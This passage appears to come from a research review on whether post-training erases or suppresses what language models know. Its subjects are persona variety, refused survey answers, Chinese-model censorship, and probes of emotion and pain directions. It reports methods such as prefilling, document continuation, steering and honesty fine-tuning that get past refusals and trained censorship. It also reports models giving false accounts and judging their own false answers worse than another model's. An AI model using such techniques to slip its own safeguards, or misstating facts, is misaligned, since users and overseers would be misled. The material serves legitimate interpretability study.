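Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked models which colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "tomato" or "optimism". Each simulated person answered twice so that real differences between people could be separated from uncertainty that everyone shares. People who really differ agree with themselves more than with others. On a score based on this difference, humans scored 15.82 and every model scored lower. Models with preference tuning scored about half a point lower on average than related models without it. Preference tuning also reduced variety in a second task, which included questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale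 or a penguin.

Persona prompts did little to restore the lost variety. Murthy and colleagues gave each simulated person a race, gender, age, home town and job, but these details added less variety than starting the prompt with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence or a scrambled one.

Nearly all of their models without preference tuning had already been fine-tuned in some other way. They dropped the only true base model, Llama 2, because it gave too many invalid answers. Their result therefore concerns a late step of post-training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) covers the earlier steps by tracking Llama 3.1 70B's survey answers from the base version onwards. The base model's answers were about 1.2 times as spread out as people's. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.81 for Western and similarly wealthy countries and 0.33 for the rest of the world.

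Much of the loss thus came from training the model to imitate example replies, before any preference tuning. The base model's 1.2 isn't ideal either, because answering partly at random also produces a wide spread. Ten accounts of grief from a base model could vary more than ten widows' accounts and still be less true to life.

Tuning may make a model's answers less varied without removing the knowledge behind them. Lake and colleagues found that a single reply from a tuned model often covers what a base model spreads across several. *Emulate or Estimate?* reports that tuned models are better than base models at estimating how opinions divide within a group, but their answers vary less when they respond as its members. Similarly, a tuned model might accurately estimate how many depressed people sleep badly, yet report bad sleep every time it answers as a depressed person.

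More training on personas won't necessarily fix this. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of how differences between assigned personas disappear, supervised fine-tuning on personas made the simulated population less varied without making individuals more faithful. Alignment is a plausible but unproven cause, according to the paper. Eeyore's patients could also be too similar, since Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much the patients differ from one another.

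### What a few hundred reactions can change

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, address more directly whether such training recovers old knowledge or teaches something new. Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, holds that a belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, coping, memory and explanations of events. Wu and colleagues trained ten tuned models on immediate thoughts alone. GPT-4o wrote 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, for each of six beliefs, which were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites.

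The test used situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one per belief. Before training, the models chose the relevant belief 16.7 percent of the time, which is chance, on questions about coping, memory and the other topics the training didn't cover. After training, they chose it 31 to 41 percent of the time. Training on neutral reactions didn't produce this increase.

The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions, models trained to react as an incapable person answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to react as a capable one. Both got these questions right when they had to answer, so the training hadn't removed the knowledge. All the models still refused 94 to 100 percent of harmful requests, so a despondent character didn't weaken their safety training.

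The models probably already had most of the connections between feeling incapable and how people cope, remember and explain their failures. It is hard to see how 343 remarks about late buses and the like could have taught them these. Two further results support this. Wu and colleagues worked out the direction in which training had moved the activations and added it to models without the training, which reproduced 30 to 60 percent of the shift. Describing the belief in a prompt shifted choices by 7 to 21 percentage points and reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 tests.

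However, when Wu and colleagues controlled for how closely each answer resembled the training text, the part of the effect specific to the belief survived in trained models but almost vanished in models given only a persona description. Some of what looks like a prompt bringing back a character may therefore be a preference for similar wording. Training also made the models express the belief largely regardless of the situation. It probably turned old associations into a new default.

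It is less clear where the old associations came from. They may come from testimony, but textbooks on cognitive therapy describe the same pattern, and the models' version is neat enough to suggest a textbook source. The pattern was less neat in the 515 adults Wu and colleagues also tested, few of whom were depressed. Adults who chose one negative belief in one kind of situation were almost as likely to choose a different negative belief in another kind as to choose the same one.

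### What a failed persona shows

Suppose a researcher tells a tuned model to speak as the woman with nerve pain, and only 21.5 percent of its replies are blunt. The weight may have stayed mostly with an Assistant acting her part, as in the earlier example. Or the prompt may have put 90 percent of the weight on the patient, but tuning had already cut her rate of blunt replies from 60 to about 23 percent. Or her rate may have been about 23 percent in the base model too, because it had learned little about people like her. From the replies alone, the researcher can't tell whether the cause is a strong default style, a change to the character herself or missing knowledge.

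Varying the details in the prompt helps separate these explanations. In *The Average Patient*, the model voiced an unusual set of symptoms as soon as the prompt supplied them, so it has the words for them but favours a typical patient. A fault that appears in every character, whatever the illness or biography, also suggests a default style, as with the long messages and early optimism in PSI-Bench. For depression, then, a strong default is the best-supported explanation. Liu and colleagues' more specific claim, that training for safety and positivity limits these portrayals, is plausible but untested, because supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples could produce much the same patient.

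Prefilling could test how strongly the model defaults to hopefulness. A researcher might let the conversation run until the simulated patient's eighth message, write a blunt first sentence for that message, and see whether the patient stays blunt or turns hopeful again within two sentences.

It is harder to rule out that a model simply lacks knowledge about people who seldom appear in its training data, and only a comparison with a base model can show whether tuning is to blame. Researchers could give the PSI-Bench profiles to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and compare its replies with those of the tuned version, which ranked first. They would need to cut off each base model reply before it continued into the counsellor's lines.

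## When a model refuses or misstates, does it still hold the accurate answer?

A simulated patient is hard to check because nobody knows what the woman with nerve pain would have written. Researchers can check answers about public opinion and history more reliably. If a model refuses to say what Jordanians think about women's education, they can compare the answer it withholds with what Jordanians told interviewers. If a Chinese model gives a false account of a crackdown, they can compare that account with the established facts. Both subjects are substitutes for testimony, but some of the questions are closely related to suffering, such as those on attitudes to domestic violence and the treatment of Uyghurs.

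### Reading an answer the model withholds

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared their answers with 1.53 million human responses. Each question has a numbered scale. One asks whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl, from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree).

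A model that refuses such a question typically opens with a word like "I", but the token distribution at that position also gives some probability to the digits. Zahraei and colleagues take the digits alone, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate the average answer. In an invented case, "I" has a probability of 0.95 and the digits 1 to 4 have 0.002, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.004. After rescaling, the digits have 10, 20, 50 and 20 percent, and the average answer is 2.8. The accuracy score is

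accuracy = 1 − |model's average − survey average| / (top of scale − bottom of scale).

If the survey average is 3.0, the withheld answer scores 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93.

Zahraei and colleagues' main result comes from 29 questions on subjects that often trigger refusals, including homosexuality, religious tolerance, gender roles and domestic violence. Accuracy averaged 0.718 where models refused and 0.690 where they answered. When the researchers compared refusals and answers to the same question, the gap was 0.025, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

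Even a small gap is evidence against erasure. If models refused because training had destroyed the answer, the digits should be less accurate when they refused than when they replied, and they weren't. But a model can score well without knowing the answer. One that gave all four digits the same probability would average 2.5 and still score 0.83 on the university question in Jordan, where the survey average is 3.0. Refused and answered questions may therefore score alike partly because the models draw on little knowledge for either.

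The gap also disappears on a broader set of questions. Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, and on the most sensitive quarter (222 questions, including the original 29), refusals and answers were equally accurate on average. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to particular topics, not general to sensitive subjects.

They found a more lasting difference when they compared the full distributions of answers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but treats the two distributions alike. On the 29 questions, the divergence from the human answers was 0.259 where the models refused and 0.320 where they answered. On the 222 questions, it was 0.318 where they refused and 0.346 where they answered. But people disagree with one another, so a flatter distribution could come closer to theirs without containing more information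 about them.

These figures pool all 26 models, and some models refuse far more than others. The distribution at refusals was closer to the survey in 11 of 17 individual tuned models on the original questions, which could easily be chance, and in 15 of 19 on the wider set.

Zahraei and colleagues also checked whether the withheld answers fit the country in the prompt. In most models, the digits favoured that country's majority view only slightly more than other countries' majority views. The answers these models withhold about Jordan are therefore mostly general and would describe its neighbours nearly as well.

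### How far to trust the first token

A model's first token may not predict its written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six tuned models multiple-choice questions and compared the option letter most probable as the first token with the option each model chose in its text. On questions about public opinion, the two disagreed 66 percent of the time in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and 13 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement.

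Zahraei and colleagues found much better agreement in their tuned models, where the most probable digit matched the written answer for 92.5 percent of nearly 600,000 answered questions. However, researchers can run this check only when the model answers. When it refuses, it is about to write something quite different, so its most probable digit may not be the answer it would have given.

The readings for single questions are also unstable. When the researchers reversed the label order for one model, so that "strongly agree" became 4 instead of 1, accuracy on a question changed by 0.147 on average, about six times the gap between refusals and answers. They therefore treat the measure as meaningful only across many questions.

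Another problem is deciding what counts as a refusal. Three people read 500 replies that the automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27 percent contained an answer. Some models wrote that they had no personal opinions and then gave a number. This mislabelling doesn't explain the result, because the gap on the 29 questions rose slightly, to 0.030, when Zahraei and colleagues excluded replies that seemed to contain an answer.

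### More refusals without less accuracy

If safety tuning destroyed what a model had learned about these countries, the answers it still gave might get worse as refusals increased during training. Zahraei and colleagues followed Olmo 3 32B through post-training to see whether this happened.

| Version of Olmo 3 32B | Refusals on the 29 questions | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
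| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After preference tuning | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final tuned model | 35.7% | 0.667 |

The base model has had no safety tuning, so its 20.5 percent presumably consists largely of replies with no usable answer. Its low accuracy probably has a similar cause. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to answer on a scale, which is a more likely reason for the jump to 0.599 than new knowledge of Jordan or Egypt.

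Between the last two rows, refusals nearly doubled but accuracy stayed the same, so whatever produced the extra refusals did no general damage to the model's knowledge of public opinion. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the refusals mainly to preference tuning, but in this series the larger increase came after that stage.

A model could keep its accuracy up by refusing the questions it would have got wrong. To rule this out, the researchers looked only at cases where every version of the smaller Olmo 3 7B had answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference tuning. But this check leaves out every question the model refused, where erasure would matter most. The only evidence for those questions is the reading of the digits.

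### Suppression and representational bias

Zahraei and colleagues use the term *suppression failure* for cases where models refuse questions they could answer well. They use *representational bias failure* for cases where models readily give wrong answers, meaning that the information in the model differs from what people believe. They sorted the 29 sensitive questions by how often tuned models refused them and how accurate the models were when they answered. Eleven were suppression failures, nine were representational bias failures, and models handled the other nine reasonably well.

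| Topic | Questions | Average refusal rate | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality and related subjects | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

Models were more accurate on domestic violence than on any other topic, although they refused more than a quarter of the time. This pattern would fit suppression, but it comes from three questions, only one of which fell into the suppression group. Most of the bias failures were on gender equality, where models often answered and were often wrong.

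A statistical clustering method placed all eleven suppression failures among the frequently refused questions, with no preset cutoff for what counted as frequent. The researchers themselves chose the cutoff between biased and acceptable answers.

The distinction is useful for testimony because the two failures need different remedies. If a model can write a blunt account of nerve pain but refuses to, a different prompt may be enough. If every patient it portrays comes to accept the pain, a prompt that only gets it to answer will produce more accounts like these. Representational bias doesn't show when the problem arose, however. Post-training may have distorted an accurate representation, or the base model may never have had one.

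### Asking as a person and asking about people

Zahraei and colleagues predicted that changing the prompt would help with suppression but not with bias. They compared telling the model to answer as a resident of a given country (a persona prompt) with asking it how an average person there would answer (an observer prompt).

The persona prompt made refusals slightly more common. Models refused the sensitive questions 24.1 percent of the time when prompted to answer as a resident, 21.8 percent when the prompt mentioned no country, and 17.6 percent when prompted to answer as an observer. Compared with the prompt that mentioned no country, the persona prompt raised accuracy by 0.031 and the observer prompt raised it by 0.081. On less sensitive questions, the persona and observer prompts worked about equally well.

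In one case, Moroccans rated violence against other people 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Gemma 3 27B refused to answer as a Moroccan, but as an observer it gave a 3. The published examples are all successes like this, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how often it occurs.

The observer prompt also changed which questions the models still refused. The digits at refusals were closer to the survey than the digits at answers with the persona prompt, but further from it with the observer prompt. Zahraei and colleagues had expected this reversal because, if the observer prompt lets a model give accurate answers that were suppressed, the remaining refusals should be on questions where the model's underlying answers are poor.

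Base models gained almost nothing from the observer prompt, which also fits the explanation. GPT-5 fits it less well, because it was among the models that gained most even though it refused sensitive questions slightly less often than neutral ones. Much of its improvement must therefore have come from something other than fewer refusals.

The observer prompt asks the model to describe what patients say, so it produces a report about them in someone else's voice, which is a drawback when the goal is testimony. It also made the models' answers less varied than people's, although it brought their average closer to the human average.

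### Switching refusals on and off

Zahraei and colleagues tested more directly whether refusal is separate from the answer by changing a model's activations as it generated replies. They strengthened or weakened a direction associated with refusing in Llama 3.1 8B, and the refusal rate on 20 questions ranged from 0 to 100 percent. At one of the settings with no refusals, 11 of the 20 replies were incoherent and the other nine were answers.

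They then found questions that a version of Tulu 3 8B, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered about one country but refused about another. Copying activations from the answered case into the refused one produced an answer in 42 of 48 pairs, while copying in the opposite direction produced a refusal in only 7.

This is good evidence that something like a switch controls refusal in that model, at least for those eight questions. It is weaker evidence that the model had an answer for the country it refused to discuss, because the copied activations could have carried over the other country's answer.

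The researchers don't entirely rule out erasure. Probes suggested that some information about differences between countries is reversed in the late layers, and they think tuning may partly counteract this information as well as suppress its expression. They ran those probes only on tuned models, so the reversal could have been there before tuning.

### False answers about censored subjects

A false answer is harder for a user to notice than a refusal. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the five from elsewhere refused less than 3 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the models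 from outside China.

Some of these answers disputed the question, others left out the main point, and a few were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

A model might give that answer because training taught it to avoid the truth, or because it never learned who Liu was. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have kept some subjects largely out of Chinese text online. Missing text can't explain everything, since the Chinese models also refused far more than the others when the questions were in English. Comparing models' answers can't show which facts a model has.

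Researchers have tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 90 questions about 12 censored subjects, including the Uyghurs, Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They chose questions that Qwen3 32B tended to get wrong. As a reference, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, and had another model check those facts.

They then tried to get truthful answers without giving the model any information about the censored subjects, so any fact that appeared must already have been in the model. The three approaches that worked best overall were placing unrelated questions and answers before the real question, having the model continue a document instead of replying as a chat assistant, and briefly training it further on examples of honesty about other matters. The table shows truthfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, as judged by another model.

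| Model | Ordinary chat | Unrelated examples | Continuing a document | Honesty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 42.8 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 17.2 | 25.8 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.3 | 76.9 | 82.6 | Not tested |

Over ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen model gave 26 percent of the listed facts by default and 73 percent after honesty training. So roughly half of the listed facts were in the model but missing from its usual answers. This is much stronger evidence of suppression than a gap of 0.025 in survey accuracy, because the facts appear in the text the model wrote.

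The approaches may work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty. Earlier exchanges on no particular topic also made Qwen3 32B more truthful. Training on a general set of chat examples helped too, but not when DeepSeek had rewritten the replies in those examples. Prefilling, which undid much of Llama 2 Chat's safety training, raised Qwen3 32B's score only to 53.4, perhaps because training a model to misstate things affects more than the opening of its reply.

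No approach removed every false claim. The share of Qwen3 32B's answers containing one fell from 36.6 to 16.9 percent at best. For DeepSeek R1, it fell from 37.6 to 5.6 percent, not far above GPT-4.1 mini's 3.9 percent. The remaining false claims could come from surviving censorship, ordinary mistakes, or subjects the models never learned properly.

### Models judging their own false answers

The researchers also asked the censored models whether their own answers were true. When told the answers came from another model, Qwen3 32B distinguished truthful from untruthful ones with 86 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 50 percent for chance. The smaller Qwen model reached 83 percent, compared with 96 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

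Asking a model directly whether its last answer contained anything false worked less well. Qwen3 32B's accuracy dropped to 75 percent, and the smaller model's dropped to 34 percent, which is worse than guessing. The smaller model therefore had information that its answer was false, but used it only when the answer seemed to be someone else's. The test left out answers of mixed quality, so these percentages would probably be lower on a full set.

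### When the base model also prefers the false version

Some of the misstatement may come from before post-training. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, paired 31 true statements on censored subjects with false alternatives. The base version of Qwen3 8B assigned a higher probability to the true statement in only 14 cases, including the statement that the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

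The base model preferred the truth for eight of nine neutral statements but only one of five provocative ones. Sanchez takes this as a sign that the model has the facts and suppresses them when the wording is provocative. But the two groups also cover different facts. For example, the neutral statement about Tiananmen is about soldiers and protesters in 1989, while the provocative one is about censorship of the subject today. The base model might have learned less about the censorship. Alibaba's choice of pretraining text could produce these results without any tuning.

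Facts and their suppression can also be hard to separate inside a model. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, identified a direction in the activations of four tuned models that marked politically sensitive questions, and removed it. Three of the models then answered accurately. The fourth described the wrong historical events 72 percent of the time, which Frank attributes to its facts and its censorship sharing the same representation. A researcher who saw only those answers might conclude that post-training had erased the history, when removing the direction had caused the errors.

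### From facts and averages to testimony

One of the questions about Falun Gong is how human rights groups have described the treatment of detainees. A model can answer it fully by listing the kinds of abuse they reported, without writing anything a former detainee would recognise as their own experience. The Qwen results therefore support the view that facts about suffering can survive training that stops a model from stating them, but they don't test whether the model can still write in the voice of someone who suffered. The survey questions on domestic violence are even further from testing this, because they record what the public thinks of it.

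Some parts of testimony could be checked against an outside standard. Researchers could give a model a depression questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, measure which score it favors on items it declines to answer, and compare those scores with patients' responses. They could do the same with surveys of people in chronic pain. This would test whether the model has an accurate picture of patients as a group. It wouldn't work for an individual account, such as that of a widow whose phone company wiped her husband's last voicemail, because there is no average to compare it with and no list of facts it should contain.

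The method also needs a refusal and a short list of possible answers, but a tuned model usually answers questions about nerve pain, even if blandly. Frank found something comparable in one family of Chinese models, where refusals on political questions fell from 25 percent to zero over three generations while answers slanted towards the government's position became more common. Anyone counting only refusals would have recorded an improvement. A softened account of pain is even harder to detect, because every statement in it may be true.

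Asking a model to judge accounts might avoid this problem. Researchers could show it a blunt account of nerve pain and a softened one, without revealing where they came from, and ask which a patient is more likely to have written. With censored history, researchers could check the model's judgements against a list of facts, but here they would need people who live with nerve pain to judge the same accounts.

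## What do a tuned model's internal states still carry about suffering?

When a model judges two accounts of nerve pain, researchers see only its written answer, which tuning may have shaped. With a probe, they can examine the model's activations instead. If tuning had erased the information, they would be able to read it from the base model's activations but not from the tuned model's.

### How researchers train and score a probe

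Training a probe takes a set of labelled texts, such as 100 that describe someone suffering and 100 that don't. The researcher runs each text through the model and saves the activation *h* at one layer and one token, often the last token of the text. Logistic regression, a common choice of probe, turns *h* into a probability:

P(suffering) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *w* · *h* is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged.

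With thousands of weights and only 200 texts, a probe can memorise its examples, so researchers test it on texts it wasn't trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the texts into five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen text about suffering scores higher than a randomly chosen text about something else. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three texts about suffering score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The text about suffering scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

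There is also a simpler method, which takes the difference between two averages:

*v* = (mean of *h* over painful texts) − (mean of *h* over control texts).

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. If activations consisted of only two numbers, and painful texts averaged (3, 1) while control texts averaged (1, 1), *v* would be (2, 0), and only the first number would affect a text's score. Researchers can also add *v* to a model's activations while it writes and see how the text changes, a technique called steering.

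Researchers often train a separate probe for each model. Equal scores then show that both models encode the information, though possibly in different places.

### Grief before and after tuning

Keeman's vignettes, such as the one with the untouched plate and the urn, let us directly compare base and tuned models on human suffering. Keeman gave each model two solved examples, asked it to name the emotion in a new text, and recorded the activation at the point where the answer would begin. The smallest tuned model scored about the same without the solved examples, so they weren't the source of the signal.

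The probes that separated emotional vignettes from neutral ones succeeded early in the network. In Llama-3-8B, they reached their best performance at layer 4 of 32 before tuning and at layer 3 after. The table covers the harder task of telling eight emotions apart and shows how the activations were arranged.

| Model | AUC for eight emotions, base → tuned | Grouping by emotion, base → tuned | Grouping by type of text, base → tuned |
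|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.954 → 0.933 | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.108 → 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.988 → 0.981 | 0.044 → 0.091 | 0.117 → 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.989 → 0.987 | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.072 → 0.133 |

The last two columns are silhouette scores. For each text, this score compares the average distance *a* to texts in its own group with the average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

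It is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. Keeman computed it once with the texts grouped by emotion and once with the vignettes in one group and 80 crowdsourced texts containing emotion words in the other.

Tuning barely affected how well the probes could identify emotions. The tuned models scored slightly lower in all three pairs, but the margins of error overlap. If tuning had erased the information the probes rely on, scores would have fallen towards 0.5.

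Tuning changed the arrangement of the internal states more. In base Llama-3-8B, a vignette about grief lay closer to vignettes about other emotions than to crowdsourced texts about grief. After tuning, texts about the same emotion moved closer together, whether or not they named the emotion. Gemma changed in the opposite direction, and the smallest Llama hardly changed.

This evidence of rearrangement is weaker than the evidence that the information survived. All the silhouette scores are close to 0, so even the best-separated groups overlap heavily. Keeman also ran 48 tests of whether vignettes about the same emotion cluster together across different topics, such as bereavement and a ruined career. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. Grief came closest to significance, in the tuned Llama-3-8B and the base Gemma.

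A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Keeman also copied activations from one vignette into the model's processing of another. At the layer where this worked best, the model switched its answer to the first vignette's emotion in 45 to 63 percent of attempts, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. The models therefore use this information, at least when asked to name an emotion.

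Tuning may have made that ability more fragile in the smallest model. When Keeman switched off the attention component of one layer at a time, accuracy on the vignettes dropped by more than 20 percent for 12 of the 16 layers in the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, but for only 7 in its base version. In the larger models, at most one layer caused a drop that large.

### A direction for pain

Keeman's eight emotions don't include pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models, 11 base and 14 tuned, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 100 sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. Another 100 control sentences described fear, anger, disgust, bad events, painless sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and neutral facts.

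Each sentence ended with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon. They subtracted the average activation for the control sentences from the average for the pain sentences. They then removed the main directions in which the control activations varied, because a difference of averages can pick up that variation by accident.

The direction separated pain from the controls on held-out sentences with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the model. Base models did about as well as tuned ones, which suggests the direction forms in pretraining and remains after post-training.

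Several checks tested whether it really tracks pain:

- **Injury without pain.** Sentences about injuries in which the person feels nothing scored between about −0.4 and +0.3, in standard deviations, while pain sentences scored between +0.7 and +0.9. The direction therefore responds a little to injury and much more to felt pain.
- **Sadness.** The pain and sadness directions had a cosine similarity of 0.38, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are unrelated.
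- **Fear.** Similarity to the fear direction was only 0.12, but this is partly because the method subtracts fear sentences. When the researchers compared both pain and fear with neutral sentences instead, it rose to 0.58. Similarity to general negative emotion rose to 0.77.

The pain direction thus shares a lot with unpleasantness in general. Word meaning also explains much of the separation. Tagliabue and colleagues built the same kind of direction from static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence, and still got an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, so a score above 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. But the word vectors mostly failed to reproduce the gap between first-person and third-person pain sentences, which scored +0.84 and −0.07 on average in the language models.

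### Whose pain does it track?

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short dialogues to see what happens in conversation. In some, the user insults, rejects or threatens the model. In others, the user is ill, grieving, abused or in crisis. The researchers took the activation just before the model's reply and expressed it in standard deviations from that model's average.

| Dialogue | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
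|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User's own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

When a user described their own suffering, the pain score fell below its level in neutral chat, while the scores for fear and negative emotion rose. Users in physical pain, such as from a migraine or a broken arm, produced the lowest pain score of all 21 categories, −1.43. The woman with nerve pain would probably produce a similarly low score if she wrote to an assistant.

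Harm aimed at the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models, including the 11 base models, so this gap doesn't show that safety tuning taught the models to ignore the user. The rise in fear and negative emotion also shows that the models registered something distressing in the users' messages.

Tagliabue and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the direction tracks the pain of whoever is about to speak. In a chat with a patient, the assistant speaks next and isn't the one in pain. When they swapped the roles, so that the assistant described its suffering and the user was about to reply, the scores hardly changed. Giving the next speaker a different identity, such as a nurse, Marie Curie or a talking teapot, also made little difference. But presenting each dialogue as a line from a novel shrank the gap between harm and suffering to about a fifth of its size in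 the typical model. They consider these tests exploratory because it was often unclear whether a model had taken on the identity.

If this explanation is right, the same woman should score high on a patients' forum, where she writes the next sentence herself. The chat format would then explain the contrast, even if what the model learned about pain had not changed.

A rival account, put forward with a modified version of Qwen3.5-4B, holds that the direction marks pain as a topic, regardless of who is suffering. Ferrara (2026) examined this account in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* by building separate directions from first-person and third-person sentences in three tuned models. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.63 and 0.73, so most of what they capture is shared. But first-person pain moved activations about twice as far along the direction as third-person pain did,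 which a pure topic signal wouldn't explain.

Ferrara also took 20 insults and threats and changed only the target. The user said them to the assistant, planned to say them to a coworker, or had heard them from a partner. At the late layer where the direction best separates pain sentences, harm aimed at the assistant raised the score less than harm aimed at the coworker or the user. Harm aimed at the assistant raised it clearly more only at some early and middle layers, 15 of 64 in the largest model and 3 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

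Neither side's account fits all of this evidence. The insults never mention a user's illness or grief, so they don't show how the direction responds to either. The safest reading is that the direction mostly encodes pain as a topic, with extra weight on the speaker's own pain. If so, a low score before an assistant's reply is poor evidence that the model failed to detect a user's pain.

### A state the model doesn't report

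Ferrara's main experiment tested whether a model's answers can identify what a probe can detect in its activations. It used tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 32B. While a model answered an ordinary question, Ferrara added the pain direction to its activations, then asked it whether anything had changed. The options were pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. As a control, Ferrara asked the same question without adding the direction, showing the model only the text it had written while the direction was being added.

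The models almost never named pain. Ferrara tested the two smaller models in 36 combinations of model version, wording and steering strength, and in 35 of them no reply named pain. In the remaining combination, 4 of 120 replies did, compared with 3 of 120 when the model was given only the text. The 32-billion-parameter model never named pain in 2,880 trials.

A probe on the model's internal state just before it answered distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 percent from the steered text alone, where chance is 50 percent. In Llama, a probe could still distinguish the injected states almost perfectly at the last layer, but injecting the pain direction barely changed the probability of the answer "pain". Injecting a direction for "ocean" made the answer "ocean" about nine times more likely, although some of that increase came from the ocean appearing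 in the text.

Training could make the models report the injected state. Ferrara trained adapters on 80 tasks, using transcripts whose wording was the same for every state, so that only the activations indicated the right answer. On 40 new tasks, the models named the state correctly every time or nearly every time. But they had mostly learned labels for particular directions. When Ferrara trained Qwen 2.5 7B on six directions and tested it on five others, the model was right at most 6 percent of the time and called sadness "pain" in every trial.

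A trained habit of denying feelings isn't enough to explain why the models so rarely named pain. They still hardly ever did so with adapters, released by Tagliabue and colleagues, that stop them from replying that an AI doesn't feel. Ferrara didn't test base models, so the experiment can't show whether post-training is the cause.

The states in this experiment are artificial, and the questions concern the assistant's own condition. The result still matters for anyone looking for lost testimony, because a model that can't produce an account when asked may carry relevant information. But a better prompt may not bring that information out, even when a probe scores well. Ferrara tried eight ways of asking the smaller models, and none produced a report of pain beyond what could be inferred from the text.

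### Claude Sonnet 4.5 became calmer and sadder

Sofroniew and colleagues found that tuning produced something close to a shift away from happiness and towards sadness in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, whereas we would expect the reverse if tuning simply made models cheerful.

For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. The direction for an emotion was the average activation over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. They then gave the base and tuned models the same prompts and measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation just before the reply. The table shows averages over all the prompts.

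| Emotion | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 |
| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 |
| Hurt | −0.003 | 0.020 |
| Grief-stricken | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Thankful | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 |
| Cheerful | 0.014 | −0.010 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 |

In the tuned model, "sad," "hurt," "serene" and "thankful" rose, while "cheerful," "playful" and "spiteful" fell. Most of the emotions that rose are low in intensity, and some are pleasant, so the model didn't just become gloomier. This partly resembles what Li and colleagues found in Olmo's stories, where sadness survived tuning and anger declined, though here "angry" barely changed.

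The base model's readings correlated with the tuned model's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, so they account for about 69 and 45 percent of the variation in the tuned model's readings. The changes from post-training were very similar on both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the assistant's general manner, with somewhat larger effects in difficult conversations.

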